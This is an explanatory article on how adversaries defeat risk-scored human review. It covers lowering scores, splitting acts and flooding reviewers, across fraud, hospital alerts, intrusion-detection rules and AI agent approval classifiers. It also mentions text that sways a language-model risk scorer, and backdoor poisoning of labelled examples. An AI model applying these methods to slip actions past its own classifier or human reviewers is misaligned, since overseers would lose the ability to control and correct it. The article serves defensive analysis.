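# Attacks on risk-triggered human review: lowering risk scores and flooding reviewers

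## How risk scores decide what a human reviews

In risk-triggered human review, software gives every incoming case a risk score, a number for how likely or how severe harm would be, and a person examines only the cases that score high enough. Banks check card payments this way, and hospitals check prescriptions. Some makers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands, use the same method for actions that need permission. People review only some cases because there are too many to check. Nobody can look at every payment a bank handles, for example, and nearly all of them are harmless.

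An adversary who wants a harmful case to go through can attack either the software that scores cases or the people who review them. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the case until its score is too low to trigger human review. In a flooding attack, the adversary leaves the harmful case unchanged but gets so many other cases flagged for review that whoever sees the harmful one approves it anyway.

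### From case to reviewer

Each case arrives with features, which are recorded facts such as the amount of a payment or the drugs a patient already takes. An estimator, which may be a statistical model trained on past cases or a list of rules, turns those features into a risk score. The system then compares the score with a threshold. Cases that score below the threshold go ahead without human review, and the rest go to a reviewer, the person who approves or stops them. Sending a case to a reviewer is called escalation, and it usually takes the form of an alert in a queue or a prompt on a screen.

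*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process for handling card fraud. Rules or predictive models score each transaction, a high enough score raises an alert, and a fraud analyst gathers evidence and writes a report. The verdict then feeds back into the rules or into the data for the model's next training. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a variation in which a layer of business rules sits between the score and the alert, and the alert goes first to the customer, then to fraud specialists if the customer does not answer.

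The threshold often depends more on staffing than on risk. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used data from the payment company Worldline, where roughly 200,000 transactions came in each day and investigators could check 100 cards. Cost and the organisation of work set that limit. The threshold was therefore the score of the hundredth-riskiest card, which changed from day to day.

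Shuster and colleagues add that real systems also send analysts some transactions at random, since a model may miss kinds of fraud that were not in its training data. But when Carcillo and colleagues gave 5 of the 100 daily checks to random transactions, detection was significantly worse than when all 100 went to the highest-scoring transactions.

In computer security, the cases are records of activity on machines and networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical site with a few dozen workstations and a million log records a day, with one or two attempted intrusions among them. An automatic detector raises alarms, and a single security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to them.

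Hospital software often scores severity, sometimes by simple addition. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) studied warnings at Geneva University Hospitals about drugs that disturb the heart's electrical rhythm. A database gives each of about 1,800 substances a score from 0 to 3, and the software adds up the scores of everything the patient is on. If the total is 4 or more, an alert interrupts the prescriber, who must choose "continue" or "cancel". For example, amiodarone, a heart drug, scores 3 and the antipsychotic haloperidol scores 2, so the two together trigger an alert. The software also counted drugs that patients were to take only as needed. Without those drugs, 72 of the 154 alerts that the researchers examined would not have appeared.

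A system can also have several thresholds. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Sichuan that sorts prescription warnings into eight levels. Physicians never see warnings at levels 1 to 4. At level 5 they see advice, at level 6 they must confirm with an extra signature, and at level 7 they must change the prescription. At level 8 the software blocks the prescription.

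With AI agents, the reviewer is commonly the user. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default before every command and file change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) links such repeated prompts to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer arrangement that allows harmless operations, such as reading files, and edits inside the user's own project. An AI classifier judges all other actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

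Published guidance for other agents follows the same pattern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact actions. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets read-only operations proceed and reserves the strictest approval for actions such as payments and data deletion.

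### Why most escalations are false

The system will make two kinds of error at any threshold. A miss is a harmful case that scores below the threshold. A false alarm is a harmless case that scores at or above it. The false alarm rate is the share of all harmless cases that the system escalates.

For a given estimator, fewer misses mean more false alarms. Anthropic published figures for its classifier that show the rate of exchange. A fast first stage, used alone, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. (The dangerous actions were a set of only 52 from real use, so the miss figures are rough.)

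Neither number measures precision, the share of escalated cases that are harmful, which depends heavily on how rare harm is. If 10 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and the system escalates 90% of the harmful cases with a false alarm rate of only 2%, the reviewer receives 9 harmful cases and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision is then 9 out of about 209, or 4.3%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the share of all cases that are harmful, d for the share of harmful cases that the system escalates and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

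precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the term with f is much larger than the other terms. In the example, raising d from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. For half of the escalations to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, with less favourable numbers. The hypothetical site has two intrusions per million log records, and each affects about ten records, so 20 records in a million are harmful. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. This was a judgement, as Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied on studies of power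 stations, mills and ships.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses the same arithmetic to estimate staffing. A network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift if it received 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day (a 2011 figure), 0.37% of data packets raised false alarms and each analyst cleared 12 alerts an hour. The calculation treats each packet as a separate case. Erbacher grants that the problem is milder for systems that analyse whole sessions, but no plausible way of grouping packets would reduce the estimate to the size of a normal security team.

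The literature also uses the term "false alarm rate" carelessly. Erbacher found security papers that define it in several incompatible ways, including as the share of alarms that are false, which is the complement of precision. The system in the worked example has a false alarm rate of 2% in the sense used here, but 95.7% of its alarms are false. Axelsson defines the term properly, but elsewhere in the same article writes of a "50% false alarm rate" and plainly means that half of the alarms are false.

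Raising the threshold improves precision. In the Worldline data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 23.33% of those that scored above 0.95 and 61.90% of those above 0.99. (The scores served to rank the cards and were evidently not probabilities of fraud.) But reviewers then don't examine any of the fraudulent cards below the higher threshold, so the choice of threshold depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with a wasted review.

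Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigned penalties to errors in handling an AI agent's actions: 50 for letting through an action that the system should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that only needed approval, and 1 for a needless escalation. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty escalated almost everything. This result holds only if the reviewer stays reliable regardless of how many actions arrive. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already shown why that is a poor assumption. They modelled an automatic detector and the human monitoring it as one system, and found that the best threshold for the detector alone was not the best for the pair. They concluded that designers should set the threshold with the human's workload in mind.

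All these measures require knowing which cases were harmful. Card fraud is usually identified eventually, but whether an agent's action was harmful may remain disputed, because people differ over how much risk is acceptable. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions three times, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The three sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about real ones, but a miss rate for such actions does depend on whose labels are used to calculate it.

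### Two routes for a harmful case

A harmful case gets through if it scores below the threshold, or if it scores at or above the threshold and the reviewer approves it. For any one harmful case, then:

**P(harm passes) = P(score below threshold) + P(score at or above it) × P(reviewer approves, given the load)**

The load is the number of escalations the reviewer must handle. It belongs in the equation because reviewers' judgement gets worse when they have too much to review. Turan's simulation splits the dangerous actions that get through in the same way, into those the software let pass and those a tired reviewer approved.

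In the worked example, one of ten harmful cases scores below the threshold, so no one reviews it. If the reviewer catches 90% of the other nine, an average of 0.9 get through, which brings the total missed to 1.9. An attacker can raise that total by lowering risk scores, so that fewer harmful cases reach the reviewer, or by flooding the reviewer, who then catches a smaller share of them.

| | Harmful cases escalated | Share of those the reviewer catches | Pass below the threshold | Pass by approval | Total that pass |
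|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Evasion alone | 40% | 90% | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Flood alone | 90% | 30% | 1 | 6.3 | 7.3 |

The percentages are illustrative, so the table can't show which attack is worse. It does show how different the two would look from inside the organisation. Evasion shrinks the reviewer's queue from 209 cases to 204, which nobody would notice. The reviewer finds between three and four harmful cases instead of eight, and a manager could easily mistake that for good news. A flood lengthens the queue, which anyone who counts escalations can see.

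The equation leaves out the random checks that some fraud systems run. These checks make little difference to the total. In the example, a 1% sample of the cases below the threshold would add about 98 reviews and have a 1% chance of including the one missed case.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "integrity" attacks, which get hostile input through by making a classifier mistake it for harmless, from "availability" attacks, which disrupt legitimate use by making the classifier treat legitimate input as harmful. Evasion is an integrity attack. Flooding is harder to classify because it uses false alarms, the usual means of an availability attack, to get hostile input through. Barreno and colleagues suspected that adversaries with no influence over a model's training would seldom cause false alarms, since there are easier ways to disrupt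 a service. But when a human reviews the inputs that score above a threshold, these adversaries have a reason to cause false alarms, because a flood of them can help hostile input get past the reviewer.

The two attacks require different resources, and an adversary who has both can combine them. For evasion, the adversary must control some features of the harmful case that affect its score. Someone with a stolen card can choose the amount and the shop but cannot change the cardholder's past spending. If a language model estimates the risk, the features may include text that the adversary wrote. AWS warns that such text could lead the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk, so it recommends using fixed rules as the deciding signal. Changing the case can also make it less useful to the adversary. Barreno and colleagues point out that a spam message disguised well enough to pass a filter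 may generate fewer sales.

An adversary who floods reviewers does not need to change the harmful case. They need an easy way to cause escalations, usually by sending filler, meaning harmless cases intended only to reach a reviewer. Barreno and colleagues give an example from email in which the adversary does not even write the filler. A spammer sends a large campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry answers bury the victim's real mail.

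The number of cases an adversary needs to flood reviewers depends partly on the false alarm rate. At 2%, the system escalates one in fifty ordinary harmless cases, so an adversary submitting such cases would need about 10,000 to double the queue in the worked example. An adversary who knows which harmless cases score high could do it with about 200.

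## How an adversary lowers a risk score

Most changes that would lower a case's risk score either cost the adversary money or reduce what the crime yields. A card thief can switch to a different device for almost nothing, but has to buy a different type of card, usually on a criminal marketplace. A thief who cuts a $2,000 purchase to $20 may well avoid review, but gets only $20 worth of goods. Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem in which the adversary looks for the cheapest change that brings the score below the threshold and still leaves the case worth submitting.

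### Cost, feasibility and gain

Write x for the original case, x′ for a changed version of it and F(x) for all the versions that the adversary could actually produce. Let s(x′) be the risk score of the changed case, t the threshold, c(x, x′) the cost of the change and g(x′) the adversary's gain if the case goes through. The adversary's problem is then:

**minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ in F(x), subject to s(x′) < t and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ**

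The last condition sets a minimum profit, τ, which is zero for an adversary who is content to break even.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) studies two kinds of adversary. The first has the same budget for every case and succeeds if any feasible change within that budget gets the score below the threshold. The second has a budget that depends on what the case is worth, so it will spend more to get a $2,000 payment through than a $200 one.

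Some of the first studies of attacks on classifiers, in the mid-2000s, considered the adversary's costs. According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely stopped doing so after 2013, when a study of image recognition found that changes too small for people to notice could make a model misclassify a picture. Most later work limited how far the adversary could move the numbers in the input, rather than how much the adversary could spend.

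Distance is a sensible way to measure changes to an image, because every pixel is the same kind of number and a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same. A payment record, however, mixes amounts, dates and categories. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone. Changing the amount to $201 seems small, but it is unclear what would count as a large change, and there is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. A thief also has no reason to keep the change small. If a $2,000 payment would also score below the threshold for human review, the thief would rather make that one.

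Prices, unlike distances, can also depend on the direction of a change. The owner of a social media account, for example, can delete posts for free but has to pay for fake likes. Costs add up across features, so an adversary may be able to afford any one of several changes but not all of them.

Some changes are impossible whatever the adversary's budget. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks, and describes the constraints that a realistic attack must respect. An applicant cannot change some features, such as a date of birth. Others accept only certain values, such as a category from a fixed list. Features must also be consistent with each other. If a form asks for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, the total must equal the sum of the other two, or a routine data check may expose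 the tampering.

The condition on gain replaces a rule from image research that a change must not alter the true label, so a changed picture of a cat must still show a cat. Kireev and colleagues drop that rule because an adversary who gets the money within budget has succeeded, whatever the true label of the changed case. For the organisation, however, a lower score is a problem only if the case is still harmful. A loan applicant who lowers the score by actually earning more, for example, has become a better risk.

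### A worked example

Suppose that the risk score comes from a logistic model, which adds up a weight for each warning sign in a case and converts the total, called the log-odds, into a number between 0 and 1. This model has three warning signs, a, b and c, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log-odds = −3 + 2a + 1.5b + 1c

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The adversary's case has a, b and c. Its log-odds are 1.5 and its score is 0.82, above the threshold of 0.4. Removing a would cost the adversary 10, removing b would cost 1 and removing c would cost 3.

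| Removed | Log-odds | Score | Cost | Below 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0 | No |
| b | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | No |
| c | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3 | No |
| b and c | −1 | 0.27 | 4 | Yes |
| a | −0.5 | 0.38 | 10 | Yes |
| a and b | −2 | 0.12 | 11 | Yes |
| a and c | −1.5 | 0.18 | 13 | Yes |
| a, b and c | −3 | 0.05 | 14 | Yes |

Feature a has the largest weight, and it is the only one whose removal is enough by itself. But the adversary would remove b and c instead, because that costs less than half as much and produces a lower score. The model is weakest where removing a feature lowers the score most per unit of cost. Removing b lowers the log-odds by 1.5 per unit of cost, compared with about 0.33 for c and 0.2 for a.

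An adversary has reason to attack only if the case is worth more to them than the evasion costs. If the case is worth 8, removing b and c leaves a profit of 4, while removing a leads to a loss of 2. If it is worth 3, no evasion is profitable. The attack also depends on what the adversary can remove. If they had no way to remove c, the lowest cost of evasion would be 10, and disguising a case worth 8 would no longer be profitable.

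The minimum cost of evasion also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, removing b would be enough, at a cost of 1. At 0.25, removing b and c would not quite be enough, and the minimum cost would be 11. An organisation that raises its threshold to reduce its reviewers' workload therefore also lowers the cost of evasion.

*Facilitating Feature and Topology Lightweighting* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of malicious accounts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The paper assumes that adversaries will disguise the features that matter most to a model, so it ranks 29 features by importance and keeps 9 of the less important ones. In the worked example, the same policy would discard feature a, the only one that is hard to fake, and keep the two that are easy to fake.

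### What the adversary knows and how they search

Anyone can list all eight versions of a case with three features, but a case with dozens of features has far too many versions to list. The adversary then needs a search method, and the choice of method depends on what they know about the model.

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of adversary knowledge. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit cases and observe the results. In a grey-box attack, the adversary has partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the model. Of the 61 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 grey-box.

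An adversary with the full model can often calculate its gradient, which shows how a slight change in each feature would affect the score. They can then change the case's features step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. This works for neural networks but not directly for models built from decision trees, which are common in fraud detection, because their scores stay flat as a feature changes and then jump.

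An adversary who doesn't have a copy of the model can query it repeatedly, changing the case a little each time and keeping the changes that help. This is easier if the system reveals the score than if it reveals only whether the case went through. The adversary can also train a substitute model to imitate the target, work out the attack on the substitute, to which they have full access, and submit the result to the target. This method relies on the two models making similar mistakes. Some attacks combine both methods, using a substitute to find a promising change and a few queries to refine it.

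Kireev and colleagues used a simple search that needs only the scores. From the current version of a case, it tries every change to a single feature, keeps the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost, and repeats until the score is low enough or the money runs out. In the worked example, it would first remove b, which lowers the score by 0.32 at a cost of 1, and then remove c. Removing both is the cheapest solution. The search can miss the cheapest solution in other cases because it never reconsiders an early choice. On card payment data, the median attack cost no more than the true minimum, but the average attack cost 1.8 times as much and a few cost over 100 times as much. The search can take thousands of queries for a single case.

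*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes why it would be hard to send thousands of test payments through a bank. Each test is a real payment with a stolen or cloned card, which costs money and may lead the bank to block the card. Many features combine the new payment with the card's past use, and it may be that no new payment can bring them to the values the thief needs. Thieves cannot observe some features at all, such as the recent rate of fraud at a particular payment terminal. The model may also change while the thief is studying it, because banks keep adapting their models to new spending habits.

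Human review makes the adversary's feedback less reliable. An investigator may review a payment after it goes through and then block the card, so an accepted payment doesn't prove to the thief that the score was low. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a thief with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid much of this problem by using each card only once. They leave open how many cards a realistic attack would need.

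### Splitting one act into several

Evasion is simplest when the score is a single number and the threshold is public, because the adversary doesn't have to search for a way to score below it. For example, US banks must report any cash deposit of more than $10,000 to the government. The amount serves as the risk score, although the report goes to the government instead of a reviewer at the bank. A customer with $49,500 in cash can avoid the report by making five deposits of $9,900.

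FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports, calls this structuring and defines it as breaking up transactions to evade the reporting and record-keeping rules. Structuring is unusually attractive to an adversary because it preserves the whole gain, with all the money ending up in the bank. The drawbacks are extra trips and the risk of prosecution.

Splitting a large cash deposit across several days avoids a cash report because the reporting rule treats each day's deposits separately. In an example from FinCEN's guidance, a customer deposits $9,900 on each of several days, and the bank does not have to add these deposits together for the cash report. But under the same guidance, banks should report the pattern itself as suspicious if it meets certain conditions.

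A case from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, shows both effects. A shop owner made 28 cash deposits of A$9,500 into a credit card account, often two in a day, along with regular deposits into a bank account. The deposits totalled more than A$2.5 million over five years. The scheme ended after a bank's report of suspicious activity led AUSTRAC to alert the police.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted roughly 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or nearly 17 million a year. By comparison, the Justice Department prosecuted only 787 structuring cases between 2009 and 2014, with 1,126 defendants, according to figures a spokesman gave for a Lincoln Daily News story. These numbers don't measure how often structuring succeeds, because they leave out customers whom nobody noticed.

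Some evidence suggests that launderers choose between methods according to how difficult and risky each one is. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) reports a statistically significant rise in structuring at US banks and money service businesses after many cash-based businesses closed in the spring of 2020. The paper suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with the takings of such businesses, which gave them a plausible reason for large deposits, and that the closures forced them to make smaller deposits, which attract suspicion. The evidence is indirect because the pandemic also changed how honest customers handled cash.

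### Measured attacks on fraud and credit models

Most fraud models use many features, so an adversary can't just find the limit and stay under it. Kireev and colleagues tested how much it would cost to evade models trained on three public datasets: about 600,000 card payments, 300,000 applications for home loans and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots. They estimated prices partly from criminal marketplaces. For card payments, the adversary could change the type of device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of card for about $20. For Twitter bots, the adversary could buy older accounts, likes and retweets.

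The table shows the share of correctly classified cases for which the search found a successful evasion, averaged over a logistic regression, a tree-based model and a neural network.

| Spending limit per case | Card payments | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45% | – |
| $30 | 57% | – |
| $1,000 | – | 80% |
| $10,000 | – | 85% |
| What the case is worth | 56% | 22% |
| None | 68% | 87% |

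An adversary with $10 cannot buy a new card, which costs $20, so the 45% success rate on card payments must have come from changing the device and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents. Allowing the adversary to buy a card raised the success rate by only 11 or 12 percentage points.

The Twitter results show how misleading a success rate can be when it ignores the adversary's gain. An adversary with unlimited money could disguise 87% of cases, but only 22% were worth the cost. The researchers measured an account's value by its number of followers, in effect pricing each follower at a dollar, so the exact figure of 22% means little. Counting only worthwhile evasions made much less difference for card payments, where most evasions were cheap.

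The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125 across the card models. On the home loan data it was between $400,000 and $600,000, because the researchers counted the whole loan as the adversary's gain and allowed changes to 28 of the 33 features. An applicant could, for example, borrow ownership of a car for $100. The researchers' search succeeded more often and found less expensive changes than a method adapted from image research.

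These results probably overstate the danger to a working bank. The adversary could query the model freely and see its scores, which Lunghi and colleagues consider unrealistic. The models also used a threshold of 0.5, whereas a fraud team would choose one to suit its costs and staffing.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Sony, shows how much the threshold matters. The researchers used 1,000 German loan applications, 300 of which counted as too risky to accept, and treated those 300 as fraud. Their model, built from decision trees, used a threshold of 0.192. Models tend to give low scores when risky cases are in the minority, as they are in this data, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of them. With the lower threshold, the model caught 82 of the risky applications in the test data, or 91%.

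The researchers then tried to disguise those applications with three existing attack algorithms, designed mainly for images, but none succeeded even once. The algorithms used 0.5 as the threshold and stopped changing an application once its score fell below that, even though the model would still have rejected it. When the researchers supplied the real threshold, all three succeeded every time. An adversary who does not know the threshold could aim for a much lower score to be safe, but that generally means more changes and a higher cost.

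At first, many of the changes were impossible, such as a negative number in a field that only allows positive ones. One algorithm produced impossible values 87% of the time, another 48% and the third 2%. The researchers corrected these values and blocked changes to credit history, age, guarantors, and sex and marital status. Feasibility limits like these can protect a model, but here the attacks' success rate stayed at 100%.

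Cartella and colleagues also tried to make the changes less noticeable to a human reviewer. They assumed that a reviewer would check 10 of the 20 fields on the form, and made the algorithms prefer changes to the others. This reduced one algorithm's changes to those 10 fields from 592 to 214, or from about seven per application to fewer than three. It could help an adversary whose case still scores above the threshold, because the reviewer would be less likely to notice the changes. No reviewers took part, so the study did not measure whether the changes would fool them.

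In one application, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, which was enough for acceptance. This change might be harder for a real applicant than for the algorithm, because a bank can check the status of accounts it holds.

In the most relevant test, researchers trained a substitute model, used it to disguise 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them to a fraud detection system that was in use at the time. The system gave 35 of them (80%) lower scores than the originals, but most of these reductions were too small for automatic acceptance. It accepted only 6 (13.6%) without a human check.

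If an adversary had the same success with the nine escalated harmful cases in the previous section's example, about 1.2 of them would drop below the threshold, and the average number of harmful cases that get through would rise from 1.9 to about 3. But 6 successes in 44 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. The researchers also assumed that the adversary had the system's training data, and, citing confidentiality, they disclosed nothing about the system or the transactions. They didn't report how often random changes would have lowered the scores, so it is hard to tell how much the substitute model contributed.

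### Changing the inputs and changing the world

The main strength of *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) is that it compares its attacks with random changes. Tabular foundation models learn in advance from a large collection of tables. An organisation then supplies some labelled examples of its own, which the model uses to classify new cases without further training. The study tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and the tree-based model XGBoost on two sets of network traffic records, some of them from cyberattacks.

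For each model, the researchers trained a small neural network as a substitute, which agreed with the model on 98% to 99% of unaltered records. They used the substitutes to work out changes to the traffic records, limiting how far any feature could move, and then tried the changed records on the real models. As a baseline, they moved every feature at random within the same limit. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the adversary gained from knowing which way to move each feature.

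The largest difference between calculated and random changes was 38.5 percentage points on the first dataset, for XGBoost, and 54.3 points on the second, for TabPFN-2.5. Calculated changes had a much larger effect than random ones in most settings, and the newer type of model was no safer than the older one.

On the first dataset, the attack on TabICL beat the random-noise baseline by 35.1 points when the changes were very small, but by only 0.6 points when the largest changes were allowed. The attack's high success rate with large changes therefore shows that the model is fragile, but it is little evidence that the attack is well designed.

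The study has two limitations as evidence about human review. Its success rate counts every correct verdict that the attack changed, so it combines attacks that passed as harmless with harmless traffic that was flagged as suspicious. The researchers also let every feature of a record change independently, without checking that real traffic could produce the result. They describe the results as a vulnerability of the models and do not claim that an intruder could exploit it on a network.

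In the same study, the researchers found a stronger attack for adversaries who can tamper with the labelled examples. They gave 10 of 2,000 examples an unusual pattern and labelled them harmless. On the first dataset, malicious traffic with the same pattern then passed as harmless 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% of the time with TabICL. Unlike evasion, this attack requires access to the organisation's own data as well as to the case.

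These studies differ in whether they tested real actions or only edited records. Kireev and colleagues allowed only changes for which they could suggest a method and a price, but they didn't check the prices by buying a card or registering an email address. Cartella and colleagues went further by submitting transactions to a real system. The evidence on structuring consists of things that people actually did.

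The best controlled evidence on real actions comes from computer security. Many organisations collect records of activity from all their machines in one system, which compares each record with a set of detection rules and raises an alert if one matches. Each rule is in effect a risk score with two values. *You Cannot Escape Me* (Uetz, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) tested 292 rules from Sigma, a widely used public collection. All of them concerned programs starting on Windows computers, the most common type of rule in the collection at the time.

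For each rule, the researchers first carried out the malicious action on a Windows 10 machine, where possible, and confirmed that the rule matched. They then looked for another way to write the command that had exactly the same effect but did not match the rule. An evasion counted only if it triggered no Sigma rule that the original command had not triggered.

They fully evaded 110 of the rules, or 38%. They partly evaded another 19, which contained several alternative conditions, because they could avoid only some of those conditions. They thought they might be able to evade 51 more but could not confirm it, often because they did not have the relevant malicious software. Another 12 rules were faulty and did not detect what they were meant to detect.

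Rewriting a command is about as good as evasion gets for an adversary. It takes almost no effort, and the attack achieves just as much because the computer does the same thing as before. If the target uses public rules, the adversary also knows them in full and can test an attack against them in private before trying it. Uetz and colleagues did not think the problem was limited to Sigma. They argued that people who write fixed rules cannot anticipate every variation of an attack, so correcting the rules one by one would not solve it.

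An intruder can also use the launderers' method against Sigma rules, splitting an action into steps that each look harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how exceptions build up in these rules, explains that a Sigma rule is applied to each record separately, without reference to earlier ones. No single rule of this type can therefore connect the steps.

The share of rules that Uetz and colleagues evaded does not measure the share of intrusions that would go unnoticed. They used the February 2021 version of the collection and tried to evade one rule at a time. An intruder usually has to perform many actions, any of which might trigger an alert. Some organisations also run software that looks for unusual behaviour. On the other hand, the researchers used only simple rewordings and found at least three for every rule they could evade.

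## Making a risk score harder to lower

The simplest defence is to leave out every feature that an adversary could fake, since faking a feature the model does not use cannot lower the score. When Kireev and colleagues tested this on their three datasets, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 77.3% for Twitter accounts, from 75.5% to 68.5% for card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans, where guessing would get 50%. A more elaborate defence is worth having only if it keeps more accuracy than leaving those features out.

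### Training on disguised cases

In adversarial training, a model learns from disguised cases as well as ordinary ones. For each training case, an algorithm looks for the affordable disguise that the current model handles worst. The model's parameters then change so that it handles that version better, and the process repeats. Write θ for the parameters, y for the case's true label, ε for the adversary's budget and "loss" for the penalty on a wrong score. Training then looks for the θ that minimises the average over all training cases of:

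**max loss(s_θ(x′), y) over all x′ in F(x) with c(x, x′) ≤ ε**

The search that Kireev and colleagues used for their attacks was too slow to produce the thousands of disguises needed for training. They instead trained with an approximation that treats choices such as device type as continuous quantities, which let them follow the model's gradient to find disguises quickly. Like other gradient-based methods, this one does not work on decision trees, which is a serious gap for fraud teams. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of robustness tests for fraud models, includes tree-based models because they remain among the strongest for this kind of data.

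When the adversary had the same budget for every case, how well the training worked depended largely on how accurately the defender guessed that budget. Attacks made a substantial profit only when the adversary spent more than the defender had assumed. A defender who had planned for $10 did badly against an adversary with $1,000. For card payments, training against a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that leaving out the fakeable features worked better. This is unsurprising, since $30 is enough to change all three of those features.

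A second version gives each training case its own budget, equal to what the case is worth minus a minimum profit. On the home loan data, Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist only evasions that would earn at least $1 million. The attack's success rate fell by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Training with one budget for all loans did little against an adversary who spent according to the size of the loan, and at a budget of $4,000 it could increase the adversary's profit. The defender still has to estimate what each change costs. If the estimate is too high, the training misses some evasions, while an estimate that is too low is safe but may reduce accuracy.

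Trees can learn from ready-made disguises instead. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, ran eight automated attacks on each of 200 malicious Windows programs that a detector had correctly identified. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 81% of the programs remained detected through all eight attacks. Adding 1,033 disguised programs to the training data raised such figures to about 95%. Ordinary performance did not suffer: the chance that the random forest scored a random malicious program above a random harmless one was 97.6%, compared with 96.2% before. (This chance is called the AUC.)

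The result probably overstates how well adversarial training works, because the disguises used in training and the attacks used in testing came from the same software package. Lunghi and colleagues call adversarial training "still a highly incomplete defense", since resistance to one kind of change typically doesn't carry over to others. In credit scoring, test attacks are also often unlike anything an applicant would do. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks do not fully reflect which changes are feasible, what borrowers stand to gain or how lenders verify applications.

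### Choosing features that are hard to fake

Rather than take the drastic step of leaving out every feature that can be faked, an organisation can weigh how well each feature predicts harm against how much it would help an adversary. Ordinary feature selection considers only prediction. It tends to discard features that overlap with others, which can leave an adversary with fewer features to change to lower the score.

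Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed choosing the set of features that maximises:

**accuracy + λ × (average number of changes needed to evade)**

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the organisation will give up for security. The method adds or removes one feature at a time. For every candidate set, it trains a model, attacks that model and counts the changes the attack needed, so it takes far more computation than ordinary feature selection.

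They tested it on a spam filter that could draw on 500 words and was set to wrongly block 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the new method and ordinary selection caught about the same share of spam. When the adversary could change up to 20 words per message, the new method always caught significantly more. The new method delayed evasion but did not prevent it. An adversary who knew which words the filter used could still get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 of them, even with only a substitute model to practise on. A second test, on malicious PDF files, showed the same pattern, but some of the differences were not statistically significant.

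The attack that needs the fewest changes may not be the one that costs the least. In the previous section's worked example, removing a is enough on its own, but removing b and c together costs less. An organisation that knows roughly what each change costs should use cost instead of count in the formula.

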